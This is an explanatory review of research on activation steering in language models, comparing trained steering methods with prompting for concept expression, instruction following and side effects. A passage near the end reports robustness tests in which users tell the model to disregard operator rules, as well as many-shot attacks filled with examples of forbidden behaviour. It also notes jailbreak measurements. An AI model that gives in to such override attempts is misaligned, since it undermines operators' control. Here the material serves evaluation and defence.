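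The program drops the least influential layers first. It ranks them by steering one layer at a time after reading the prompt and measuring how much the attention outputs change across the network. It also skips steering when the unsteered model's second most likely token is less than half as likely as its first, because no other token could then pass the check. This saves time and limits steering to points where the model was close to undecided. Prompts also seem to have their strongest effect at such points, at least in the sycophancy examples.

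Kang and Kim tested DIRECTER on Llama-3.1-8B. On a version of IFEval that separates the task from the conditions, the share of answers meeting every condition rose from 73.5% to 78.8%. Their clearest result comes from word problems with a required output format:

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |
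| PASTA, tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |

PASTA, an earlier method, reduces attention to everything except the instruction. It gets the format right but lowers accuracy on the problems by 20 points, while DIRECTER improves both. Worked examples do as well as DIRECTER here, but they help less on Kang and Kim's other tests. An LLM judge that ignored formatting rated 91.7% of DIRECTER's IFEval answers as completing the task, compared with 84.8% without steering.

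The check seems to matter more than the way of steering. When the number of steered layers was fixed instead, accuracy rose slightly for small numbers and then dropped steeply. Adding the check to PASTA and to another attention method, both at their recommended strengths, also prevented much of the damage they otherwise caused. However, DIRECTER's gains on IFEval were smaller on the four other models Kang and Kim tried, ranging from 0.3 points on Llama-3.2-1B to 3.2 on Qwen2.5-3B. DIRECTER also generates about 16% fewer tokens per second, a far larger slowdown than the other methods in this section cause, and it requires marking which part of the prompt is the instruction.

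The check would probably work badly for unrelated concepts. In a pretzel recipe, an unsteered model might give "salt" 90% and "bridge" 2%. "Bridge" could then pass only with a threshold of about one-fiftieth, which would also let through many words that make no sense. At Kang and Kim's threshold of one-half, the model would write a good recipe that never mentions a bridge. The check suits concepts that can be expressed by choosing between plausible words, such as a formal or cheerful tone. A topic that the request would never bring up requires some words that are unlikely under the unsteered model, and it is hard to allow those without also allowing nonsense.

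## Training the intervention to meet both demands

Several methods train the steering intervention on example answers that respond to a request while including an unrelated concept. These answers can teach the model, for example, where to mention a bridge in a recipe. A check on each token can't teach this, though it can stop the recipe from turning into nonsense. The methods depend on the quality of the example answers.

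### What the examples teach

The simplest training objective is the language-modelling loss. Given a request and an example answer that contains the concept, training adjusts the intervention to minimise:

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the example | request, earlier tokens, steering)

The training loss covers every token of the example. In AxBench's answer that compares a fixed asset to a protein, the loss rises if steering makes either "protein" or "finance" unlikely. DiffMean penalizes neither failure, because it averages activations without testing what the model would write.

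However, this protection depends on the quality of the example answers, and GPT-4o-mini was free to sacrifice coherence when it wrote them. A method trained on such answers may learn to replace explanations with metaphors, but none of the studies discussed here tests this. It could be tested by training the same method on answers that explain the subject before bringing in the concept, then comparing how well the steered model answers.

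Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison in *HyperSteer*. Because Gemma-2-2B assigns very low probability to some of GPT-4o-mini's answers, they also tried training on answers that Gemma wrote when prompted for the concept. Steering worked better with GPT-4o-mini's answers. Gemma's answers may have been worse, but Sun and colleagues also suspect that the judge, which is GPT-4o-mini too, scores text from its own model higher. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which uses AxBench to test a model built for steering during pretraining, also notes that the same model writes the examples and grades the results. If the judge does have this bias, it gives trained methods an advantage over prompting, because a prompted Gemma model still writes in its own style.

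AxBench also has a larger collection with about 16,000 concepts and 72 examples of each, or roughly 1.1 million answers. Wu and colleagues limited the answers to 64 tokens, and the average length is 62, so most of them must stop partway through. A method trained on them learns to begin an answer that includes the concept but has few examples of how to finish one.

### A detector and a vector in one

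ReFT-r1, the method that Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, uses one direction w, of length one, both to detect the concept and to steer. For each token i, the detector computes:

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

During training, every token then receives the same push, whose size is the average of the k highest detector values:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + (average of the k highest a) × w

Suppose the detector gives 0, 1, 6, 0 and 4 on five tokens, and k is 2. The average of 6 and 4 is 5, so all five tokens receive 5w. The training objective adds a penalty to the language-modelling loss:

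loss = −Σ log p(next token of the example | request, earlier tokens, steering) + λ × (sum of the other a)

In this example, the other values add up to 1. The penalty, weighted by the constant λ, makes w more likely to respond only to a few tokens that express the concept. When the model answers a new request, there is no text containing the concept to measure, so the push is the usual steering factor times a typical maximum activation.

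Only the language-modelling loss directly preserves instruction following. The penalty might help indirectly by preventing w from encoding features that appear throughout the examples, such as GPT-4o-mini's style.

Because ReFT-r1 steered so much better than the other single directions in AxBench, Wu and colleagues suggested that learning detection and steering together might be the key to further progress. In their follow-up paper, they retrained a plain vector with no detector and it beat ReFT-r1 in all four settings, which casts doubt on this suggestion. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ReFT-r1, because in the original paper they had chosen its training settings by how well it detected concepts. They chose settings for the original supervised steering vector the same way, which may be one reason it steered so badly.

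The plain vector also benefited from training at several strengths. For each example, Wu and colleagues drew the strength α at random from ten values between 2 and 20. Bao and colleagues note that the older practice of training only at α = 1 fails to produce effective vectors. Varying the strength made the results less sensitive to the other training settings. It may also help the model keep following the instruction, because the vector is trained to reproduce the whole example answer at both low and high strengths, but nobody has measured that effect separately.

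A model steered by a trained shift in its activations can follow instructions nearly as well as one whose weights were changed. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares a shift adapter, which learns such a shift, with LoRA, which changes the weights, on AxBench's 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B. The concept scores were 0.965 for the shift adapter and 0.983 for LoRA. The shift adapter's instruct score was 0.09 lower than LoRA's, and its fluency score was 0.02 lower.

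### Learning from pairs of answers

The language-modelling loss uses only answers that contain the concept. Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), the main method in the follow-up paper, also uses a neutral answer to each request, which gives 72 pairs of answers per concept. For example, the casino-themed answer about fantasy houses is paired with a plain list of houses. Both answers address the same request, so they differ mostly in whether they contain the concept, though they may also differ in quality.

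RePS trains the vector in two directions. Let L be the average log-probability per token of an answer. When steering forward, with αv added as usual, the concept answer should win:

forward margin = β⁺ × L(concept answer) − L(neutral answer)

When steering backward, the neutral answer should win:

backward margin = β⁻ × L(neutral answer) − L(concept answer)

The backward direction doesn't subtract a fixed amount. It removes whatever part of h already points along v:

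h ← h − (max(0, h · v) / |v|²) × v

The loss falls as either margin grows:

loss = −log sigmoid(forward margin) − log sigmoid(backward margin)

The weights β⁺ and β⁻ depend on the probability the unsteered model assigns to each complete answer. β⁺ is the log-probability of the neutral answer minus that of the concept answer, with a minimum of 1. β⁻ is the same with the answers swapped, so it is usually 1.

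As a made-up example, suppose both answers have 80 tokens, and the unsteered model gives the neutral answer a log-probability of −80 and the concept answer −200. β⁺ is then 120. Raising L for the concept answer by 0.1 during training increases the forward margin by 12, while lowering L for the neutral answer by the same amount increases it by only 0.1.

By this formula, the forward half of RePS is close to the language-modelling loss, with extra weight on examples to which the model assigns low probability. This probably helps the model follow the instruction, because the main incentive is to write an answer that includes the concept and still addresses the request. A strong incentive to make neutral answers unlikely could drive the model away from ordinary, helpful text. The backward half also helps preserve instruction following, because the model must still produce an ordinary answer when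 the vector's direction is removed.

An earlier preference method, BiPO, judges each answer's probability relative to the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model close to it. Wu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong constraint for unrelated concepts. An unsteered model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so steering has to move well away from it. These are the overall scores for a single vector, at layer 20 for the two Gemma-2 models:

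| Training objective | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 0.173 | 0.217 | not tested | not tested |
| Language modelling | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

RePS beat the language-modelling loss in 16 of 18 comparisons across models, layers and kinds of intervention. The improvement is therefore fairly dependable, but it is small on the larger models. The vector trained with RePS beat prompting in only one setting, layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where it scored 0.756 and prompting scored 0.698.

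Wu and colleagues show the concept, instruct and fluency scores only in charts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from following the instruction. Their samples at an excessive strength give little sign of improvement there. Asked which herbs can be dried, a model steered toward positive sentiments with a RePS vector wrote rambling phrases about joyful gatherings, while the same model steered with a vector trained by language modelling wrote a string of disconnected words. The RePS output is slightly more readable, but neither mentions a herb.

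They also tried to preserve instruction following directly. They suspected that steering every token lowers the instruct and fluency scores, so they trained two kinds of gate to vary the steering strength from token to token. Neither gate helped noticeably, whereas the gate in Prompt Steering Replacement often did. Stopping the steering after a set number of tokens also made little difference, as did using a language model to analyze bad answers and write training examples to correct them.

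### Using the same vector to suppress a concept

Because RePS trains in both directions, Wu and colleagues also tested whether its vectors could keep a concept out of an answer. They rewrote requests to encourage the concept and steered with a negative α. The suppression score is the harmonic mean of the instruct score, the fluency score and 2 minus the concept score, so an answer gets the top score only if it leaves out the concept and stays on topic.

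| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-modelling vector | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| RePS vector | 0.929 | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Prompting | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |

Prompting clearly worked best on every model. RePS helped only on the two larger models, perhaps because training and testing suppress the concept differently. In training, the backward step removes only as much of the direction as h contains. At test time, a negative α subtracts the same amount from every token, which can make h point in the opposite direction along that axis, and this never happens in training.

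The ranking reversed when the user told the model to disregard the operator's rule. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that a program can check, such as including at least four hashtags, and tried to suppress the behaviour while the user demanded it. On Gemma-3-27B, the RePS vector scored 0.734 and a prompt placed before the request scored 0.275. The prompts did worse on larger models, which are better at following the user's instruction to ignore them.

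Wu and colleagues also tried many-shot attacks, which fill the request with up to 200 examples of the forbidden behaviour. On Gemma-3-12B, the vector held up much better than a prompt placed before the request, but only about as well as one placed after it.

### A vector written for each request

RePS produces one vector per concept and uses it for every request. HyperSteer trains a second language model, called a hypernetwork, to generate a new vector for each request. The hypernetwork takes the concept's description as input, and its last layer outputs the steering vector. HyperSteer then adds this vector to the steered model at every token. During training, the language-modelling loss is used to update the hypernetwork while the steered model stays fixed.

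Sun and colleagues built three versions, which differ in what the hypernetwork knows about the request. One receives only the concept's description. Another also reads the request as text. The third uses attention to read the residual-stream vectors that the steered model itself computes for the request. These are the overall scores at layer 20, for concepts in the training data and for new ones:

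| Information about the request | 2B, known concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, known concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| The steered model's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

Access to the steered model's activations is the feature most likely to preserve instruction following. It lets the hypernetwork produce a different casino vector for a question on fantasy novels than for one on finance, and avoid directions that would erase the steered model's representation of the request. Access to text alone helped much less, although the text contains the same request. The hypernetwork may have trouble working out from text how another model represents the request, but the versions also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't show whether this is the cause.

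Sun and colleagues report only overall scores, so readers can't tell whether the extra information improved the instruct score or only the concept score. Their ten sample answers suggest that missing concepts remain the more common problem. Five answers succeed on both counts, three follow the instruction but omit the concept, one expresses the concept but doesn't follow the instruction, and one does neither. On the smaller model, the mean score of 0.608 for new concepts also implies that at least 39% of the answers received a zero on at least one grade.

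The largest version of the hypernetwork is about as big as the model it steers. Training it takes a lot of compute, but that compute is shared across all the concepts. Sun and colleagues estimate that a ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion operations to train. To reach the same loss, HyperSteer needs around 1,600 trillion operations per concept when there are few concepts, and about 88 trillion when there are thousands. By their fitted curve, HyperSteer starts to need less compute per concept than ReFT-r1 at around 280 concepts. It makes little sense for a company that wants one tone of voice, but it could suit a service whose users type in their own concepts.

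### Moving the activations in several steps

HyperSteer still adds one vector to every token. FLAS, the flow-based method in *Beyond Steering Vector*, calculates a different push for each token and does so in several steps. Its central part is a small trained network, u, which takes a token's current vector h, the time t and the concept's description c, and outputs a velocity, meaning a direction and speed. The program follows that velocity for a short time, recalculates it from the new position and repeats:

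hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) × u(hₖ, kT/N, c)

N is the number of steps, normally 3. T is the total time and works like a steering strength. If u always gave the same output, the formula would reduce to ordinary steering with α = T.

Suppose T is 2, N is 3, and a token starts at (0, 0). Each step then lasts two-thirds of a unit of time. If the velocities are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 3), the token moves to (2, 0), then (2, 2), then (2, 4). The path bends because the velocity changes direction after the first step. The real paths have a similar shape, starting in a direction common to all concepts and then turning toward a region specific to one.

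Training again uses the language-modelling loss on answers that contain the concept. For each batch, the researchers draw the strength T at random between 0.5 and 2, so the network has to produce good answers across that range. They also penalise final velocities that point in similar directions for different concepts. Without this penalty, the overall score for new concepts on Gemma-2-2B fell from 1.015 to 0.932, and the damage was worse at high strengths. At T = 4, the fluency score was about 0.2 without the penalty and 0.85 with it. The concept score with the penalty reached 1.33.

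The intervention probably preserves instruction-following mainly because u takes each token's vector into account. It can push hard where the concept fits and gently where the answer needs an ordinary word. The pushes vary a lot between tokens, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. On Gemma-2-9B, the intervention's instruct and fluency scores stayed high over the whole range of T, while those of ReFT-r1 and DiffMean collapsed at high strengths.

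*Beyond Steering Vector* concludes that effective steering needs curved paths with several steps. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the later layers receive only the end point, (2, 4) in the example, which a single push could have reached directly. Extra steps may help simply because they give the network more computation to find the end point. The score rose from 0.837 with one step to 0.970 with two, and going from three to ten added only 0.005. Comparing three steps with a single step through a network three times as deep could separate the two explanations.

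The extra computation also slows the model down. FLAS took about 1.5 times as long to generate text on Gemma-2-2B and 1.4 times as long on Gemma-2-9B. HyperSteer barely affects generation speed, but it more than triples the time to process the request.

### How far ahead of prompting

These are the overall scores at layer 20 for the main trained methods, with prompting for comparison:

| Method | Training data | 2B, known concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, known concepts | 9B, new concepts |
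|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 144 examples per concept | 0.509 | can't steer | 0.630 | can't steer |
| RePS vector | 72 pairs per concept | 0.606 | can't steer | 0.892 | can't steer |
| HyperSteer | About 16,000 concepts | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | About 16,000 concepts | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | None | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

FLAS has the highest score in every column, and it uses T = 2 throughout instead of choosing a strength for each concept. But *Beyond Steering Vector* takes the other methods' scores from earlier papers, which limited answers to 128 tokens, while FLAS could write up to 256. Longer answers tend to score higher on this benchmark. The new concepts also differ, because Wu and colleagues never released their list and the FLAS researchers drew their own 100. FLAS's lead of 0.253 on the smaller model may well hold in a fair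 rerun. Its lead of 0.022 on the larger one is about the size of the sampling error and could disappear.

A higher score also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In one published comparison, the user asks why the stars are visible in the countryside but not in the city, and the concept is numerical references. The prompted model's answer explains light pollution but includes no numbers, so it scores 0 overall. FLAS scores 1.2 for an answer that attributes a count of 181,000 artificial lights to a government agency and mentions $1,200 of environmental damage. The numbers express the concept but make little sense, and the prompted answer would be more useful to a reader who wanted to know about stars. AxBench's judge doesn't score accuracy, and training on examples written without much concern for coherence does little to discourage invented facts.

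### What counts as a new concept

Steering toward a concept from its description alone is an advantage over RePS, which takes five to eight minutes of training per concept. AxBench had already tried this by training a model to predict ReFT-r1 vectors from descriptions. The predicted vectors scored 0.415 and 0.466 on new concepts, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for vectors trained on those concepts. HyperSteer and FLAS do much better on new concepts than ReFT-r1 does on concepts it was trained on.

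The new concepts may closely resemble the training concepts, though. Both come from the same lists of SAE labels, which contain many near-duplicates. Wu and colleagues point out a cluster that includes "terms related to programming errors and error handling" and "error messages related to system calls and file operations". If one label is in the training data and the other is in the test, the network has already been trained on a very similar concept. A stricter test would remove whole clusters from training, or use personas and tones that don't appear in SAE lists.

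As the number of training concepts grew, FLAS overtook the published prompting score on Gemma-2-2B somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and was still improving at 16,000. Nearly all the gain was in the concept score, while the instruct and fluency scores hardly changed. Adding more examples of the same kind therefore makes the model more likely to express the concept, but doesn't make it better at following the instruction.

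## How steering compares with prompting when side effects are counted

Some trained methods beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. That score covers only two side effects of steering, off-topic answers and text that reads badly, and it reflects each method at only one chosen strength. A steered model could score well and still have become worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a harmful request.

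### Curves instead of best scores

The better of two steering methods can depend on how much coherence an operator will give up. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how strongly steered models expressed personality traits at two levels of coherence. On Qwen2.5-7B, DiffMean scored 74.8 when coherence was 80 out of 100, slightly ahead of a trained vector at 71.6. When coherence matched that of a prompted model, DiffMean fell to 34.8, while the trained vector fell less, to 48.8.

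Xenos and colleagues found a similar reversal when they changed the minimum quality an answer had to reach. Their method led at cutoffs of 75, 80 and 85. At 90, it raised expression of the target by 17%, while an earlier method, Linear-AcT, raised it by 25%. Methods with weak effects lose little when the cutoff rises, because their answers already meet the stricter standard.

A trade-off curve plots how strongly a method expresses the concept against its side effects, across all steering strengths. If one method expresses more of the concept at every level of side effects, it is better whatever the operator's priorities. If the curves cross, the choice depends on what level of side effects the operator will accept. A steering prompt has no strength to vary, so it gives a single point. A steering method is clearly better than the prompt only if it can express more of the concept without worse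 side effects.

### Eleven side effects

Yang and colleagues drew these curves for a much wider range of costs in SteerScope, a test suite from October 2026. They ran 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods change activations, and the others are two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is AxBench's concept score, and three cover how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training data. The other eleven measure side effects:

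| What could get worse | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Answers to ordinary requests | AxBench's instruct and fluency scores |
| Following checkable conditions | IFEval |
| Knowledge and language understanding | MMLU and SuperGLUE |
| Mathematics | The easiest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions |
| Social bias | Two scores from BBQ, for questions with and without enough information to answer |
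| Safety | Two scores from JailbreakBench, for unsafe answers and for refusals of harmless requests |

Yang and colleagues compare each metric with its value for the unsteered model and divide the loss by the metric's range, which is 2 for the instruct and fluency scores and 1 for the rest:

loss = (score without steering − score with steering) / range

They reverse the sign for metrics such as bias, where lower is better, and then average the eleven losses. Suppose steering lowers the instruct score from 1.9 to 1.5 and MMLU accuracy from 55% to 50%, and changes nothing else. The losses are 0.2 and 0.05, so the combined side effect is 0.25/11, or about 0.023.

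On both models and at every strength tested, every activation method that expressed the concept more than prompt steering also had a greater combined side effect. For most methods with an adjustable strength, side effects grew as concept expression increased. Methods trained on example answers generally had a better trade-off between the two than untrained methods like DiffMean.

This result does not show that prompting is better in every respect. Some steering methods express the concept more strongly than prompting does, and an operator who needs that may accept the side effects. Some also do better than prompting on a particular ability, and the ranking of methods varies from one side effect to another, especially on the smaller model.

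Averaging also lets an apparent improvement on one metric cancel a loss on another. A model that writes nonsense rarely gives usable help with a harmful request, and one that guesses at random may look less biased. Both effects would make strong steering look less damaging than it is, so they are unlikely to explain why prompting did well.

### What the extra concept costs

Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), applied at all layers, is the clearest example of a method that comes out ahead under AxBench's criteria but behind under SteerScope's. At the factor that gave the best overall score, it raised the concept score over no steering by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. The combined side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, respectively.

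Yang and colleagues also report AxBench's grades separately for 50 concepts, as changes from the unsteered model. These are the results in English:

| Model and method | Concept gain | Instruct loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B, simple prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
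| Gemma-2-9B, prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B, simple prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B, PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |

PSR has the highest overall gain on both models, but its instruct and fluency losses make up only a small part of its combined side effect. On the larger model, they contribute 0.15 to a total of about 1.32 across the eleven metrics, or roughly a tenth, and on the smaller model about a quarter. These shares are rough because the combined figure covers more concepts, but most of the damage must be to abilities that AxBench doesn't test.

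How much this matters depends on the product. Getting worse at competition mathematics matters little for an assistant that only suggests recipes, but it is a problem for a general-purpose assistant, whose operator might not notice the loss by reading ordinary answers.

The simple prompt in the table tells the model to include the concept even if the result makes no sense. On the larger model, this prompt brought in slightly more of the concept than PSR, but its instruct loss was more than twice as large. So prompting can also reach high concept scores if the wording is blunt enough, but it interferes more with the instruction than PSR does.

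PSR also needs more data. In a separate test with only 24 training examples per concept, its overall gain was 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger one, below prompting's 0.79 and 1.06. FLAS did worse here than in its own paper, probably because it was trained on 500 concepts instead of about 16,000. On Gemma-2-2B, it gained 0.62 in English, while prompting gained 0.84.

### Requests in other languages

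To see whether the effects of steering carry over to other languages, Yang and colleagues used the same 50 concepts with matching requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They kept each method's strength fixed and compared the steered model with the unsteered model in the same language. "Other" in this table is the average over the four languages besides English, for Gemma-2-2B:

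| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Instruct loss, English | Instruct loss, other | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 1.029 | 0.111 | 0.197 | 100% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.312 | 1.339 | 0.484 | 0.585 | 92% |
| RePS vector | 0.919 | 0.893 | 0.479 | 0.820 | 57% |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.343 | 0.721 | 57% |
| DiffMean | 0.314 | 0.309 | 0.265 | 0.606 | 46% |
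| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.465 | 0.671 | 0.572 | 43% |

In languages other than English, most methods express the concept about as strongly as they do in English, but the model follows the instruction less well. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect in English to compare, 11 had a greater instruct loss in the other languages and 9 had a greater fluency loss. DiffMean's instruct loss more than doubled. Prompting's also grew, but even in the other languages it was smaller than any other method's instruct loss in English.

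FLAS is an exception because more than half of its concept gain disappeared. Its instruct loss fell slightly, which makes sense if the intervention had less effect overall.

The model's weaker ability in Korean or Chinese can't explain these losses by itself, since each comparison is within one language. It may still contribute, because steering of the same strength could override a request more easily if the model represents that request less distinctly in Korean than in English. Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

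Most activation methods kept more of their overall gain on Gemma-2-9B than on the smaller model, with all-layer PSR keeping 96% and DiffMean 88%. Prompting kept 95%, slightly less than it had on the smaller model. However, DiffMean's instruct loss still rose from 0.379 to 0.666, while prompting's rose from 0.038 to 0.079. An operator who tunes a vector on English requests should therefore test it again in every language users will write in, and check instruction following as well as whether the concept appears.

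### When weak steering improves other abilities

Yang and colleagues found that some steering methods, at low strengths, improved scores unrelated to the concept, including accuracy on MMLU. When they reversed the direction of steering on Gemma-2-2B, these gains disappeared or became losses. The gains therefore seem to depend on the direction of steering, not just on disturbing the model slightly.

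This appears to contradict Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who proved that steering in either direction raises cross-entropy loss. But their theorem is about average loss on the training text, for a model that already predicts that text perfectly. An exam is a different set of text, on which the model makes mistakes. Their formula for steered probabilities gives this change in loss on a single question, for small α:

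change in loss ≈ α × (average M of the model's predictions − M of the correct answer)

M measures how much steering favours a token. On the training text, the differences in brackets average to zero, leaving only the α² term in the theorem. They don't have to average to zero on an exam, so if the correct answers tend to have a higher M than the model's own predictions, weak steering helps and steering the opposite way hurts.

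Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 45% and a wrong one 55%, and M is 0.5 for the correct option and 0 for the other. Steering at α = 1 raises the correct option to 57%, so the model now gets the question right, while steering at α = −1 lowers it to 33%. Both changes can occur with only a small increase in loss on general text.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to entanglement, meaning the steered concept and the tested ability share part of their representation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) gives this some support. It measures how steering toward each of 67 behaviours affects the others on three models, and reports widespread side effects that often run in only one direction. Steering toward one behaviour can also strengthen another, while steering toward the second weakens the first. The similarity between two steering vectors explained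 at most 23% of these effects, so comparing vectors isn't enough to predict them.

The MMLU gains could also come from a change in the model's bias toward particular answer letters. SteerScope reads the model's answer from the probabilities of the options, and small models often favour one letter. A vector that happened to reduce this bias would raise accuracy, and its reverse would lower it, even if the concept had nothing to do with the exam. Shuffling the options would help separate the two explanations. Either way, an operator shouldn't expect to improve a model by steering it gently toward an arbitrary concept.

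### Broad concepts and exact words

Prompting's advantage depends partly on how specific the concept is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that sets out concepts at three levels. The broadest level defines what to express, such as autonomy. The middle level defines how to express it, for example through self-directed choice. The most specific level requires exact wording, such as the term "self-authored".

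SteerEval has 72 concepts, split evenly among personality, sentiment and features of language. Unlike AxBench, it uses questions written for each concept, then reworded so that they don't give the concept away. An LLM judge grades the concept, instruction and fluency from 0 to 4, and the combined score is again a harmonic mean. For activation steering, Xu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept on separate validation questions. These are the average combined scores on Gemma-2-9B:

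| Method | Broad | Middle | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompting with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering and prompting are practically tied on broad concepts. When a concept requires exact wording, a prompt can quote the words, but steering with DiffMean does no better than not steering at all. The search chose a DiffMean factor of 1, the lowest in its results, for 18 of the 24 concepts at this level, presumably because no strength produced the required words and stronger steering only made the answers worse.

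Steering and prompting tie at the broad level but fail in different ways. For personality, DiffMean steering expressed the trait more strongly than the prompt without examples (a concept score of 3.16 versus 2.57) but answered the question less well (an instruct score of 3.28 versus 3.83).

Xu and colleagues say that steering can match or even outperform prompting on broad concepts, but it does so mainly when the prompt has no examples. At the broad level, the better of DiffMean and RePS beat that prompt in 7 of 9 combinations of model and subject. Adding three examples to the prompt reversed most of these results. Across all levels, steering beat both kinds of prompt in only 3 of 27 combinations, and each combination covers only eight concepts.

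On Qwen2.5-7B, increasing the steering strength tended to raise the concept score, but past a certain point the instruct and fluency scores dropped, so the combined score peaked at a moderate strength. This pattern was clearest for broad concepts. At the two more specific levels, increasing the strength gave smaller and less consistent gains.

These results suggest that AxBench is particularly hard for activation steering partly because many of its concepts are narrow, not only because they are unrelated to the requests.

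### The case for steering anyway

The best argument for activation steering is still that operators can adjust its strength. They can also edit a prompt from "mention this briefly" to "mention this throughout", but the size of that edit's effect is hard to predict. Finer control is useful when the right amount of a concept varies between users or conversations.

Steering can also reach high levels of concept expression. Yang and colleagues consider this its main remaining advantage, even though no activation method beat prompting on their combined measure. This holds on Gemma-2-2B, where all-layer PSR expressed the concept much more strongly than either prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, the blunt prompt also reached a high level of expression, so steering's advantage there is that it interfered less with following the instruction.

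Another common argument for steering is that it is harder to attack. Heyman and Vandeputte cite this as a reason to use steering, since a malicious prompt can override a steering prompt, but they don't test the claim. Earlier tests did find that users could get a model to drop a prompted concept more easily than a steered one. This is evidence that steering is better at keeping a concept in place, but it doesn't show that steering is safer in general. A vector that a user can't override may still make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, which is why SteerScope measures jailbreaks separately.

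### Objections to the comparison

SteerScope weights every side effect equally, which few operators would do. To test how much this matters, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method expressed more of the concept than prompting while causing less combined harm. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method did so in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figures were 88.6% and 92.1%. An operator who cares about many side effects is therefore unlikely to find a method that beats prompting on both concept and harm, but one who cares about only one or two has some chance.

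Reweighting can't correct for what the metrics leave out or for the choice of tasks on which the model is steered. Much of the measured harm comes from steering a model towards a concept such as rental equipment during exams, where nobody would want it mentioned. An operator could turn steering off for mathematics questions, but would need a reliable way to recognise them.

The choice of layer is a more serious problem for single-layer methods. SteerScope applies them all at layer 20, which is about halfway through Gemma-2-9B but more than three-quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B. In earlier AxBench results, a RePS vector on the smaller model scored clearly better at layer 10 than at layer 20, so SteerScope probably understates how well single-layer steering can work on that model. All-layer PSR doesn't have this problem, and it still had greater side effects than prompting.

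Each point on a curve also uses the same factor for all concepts, and choosing one for each concept would probably improve the steering curves.

Both models are small by current standards and belong to the same family. Prompting should work better on larger models, but PSR's disadvantage in instruction following might also shrink further, since it reduced instruction following much less on the 9B model than on the 2B model. PSR's combined side effect didn't shrink from 2B to 9B, and two sizes are too few to show a trend.

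The list of methods also omits PrOSV, which did much less damage to mathematical ability than steering every token. It omits prompting combined with steering too, which did very well in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of format conditions.
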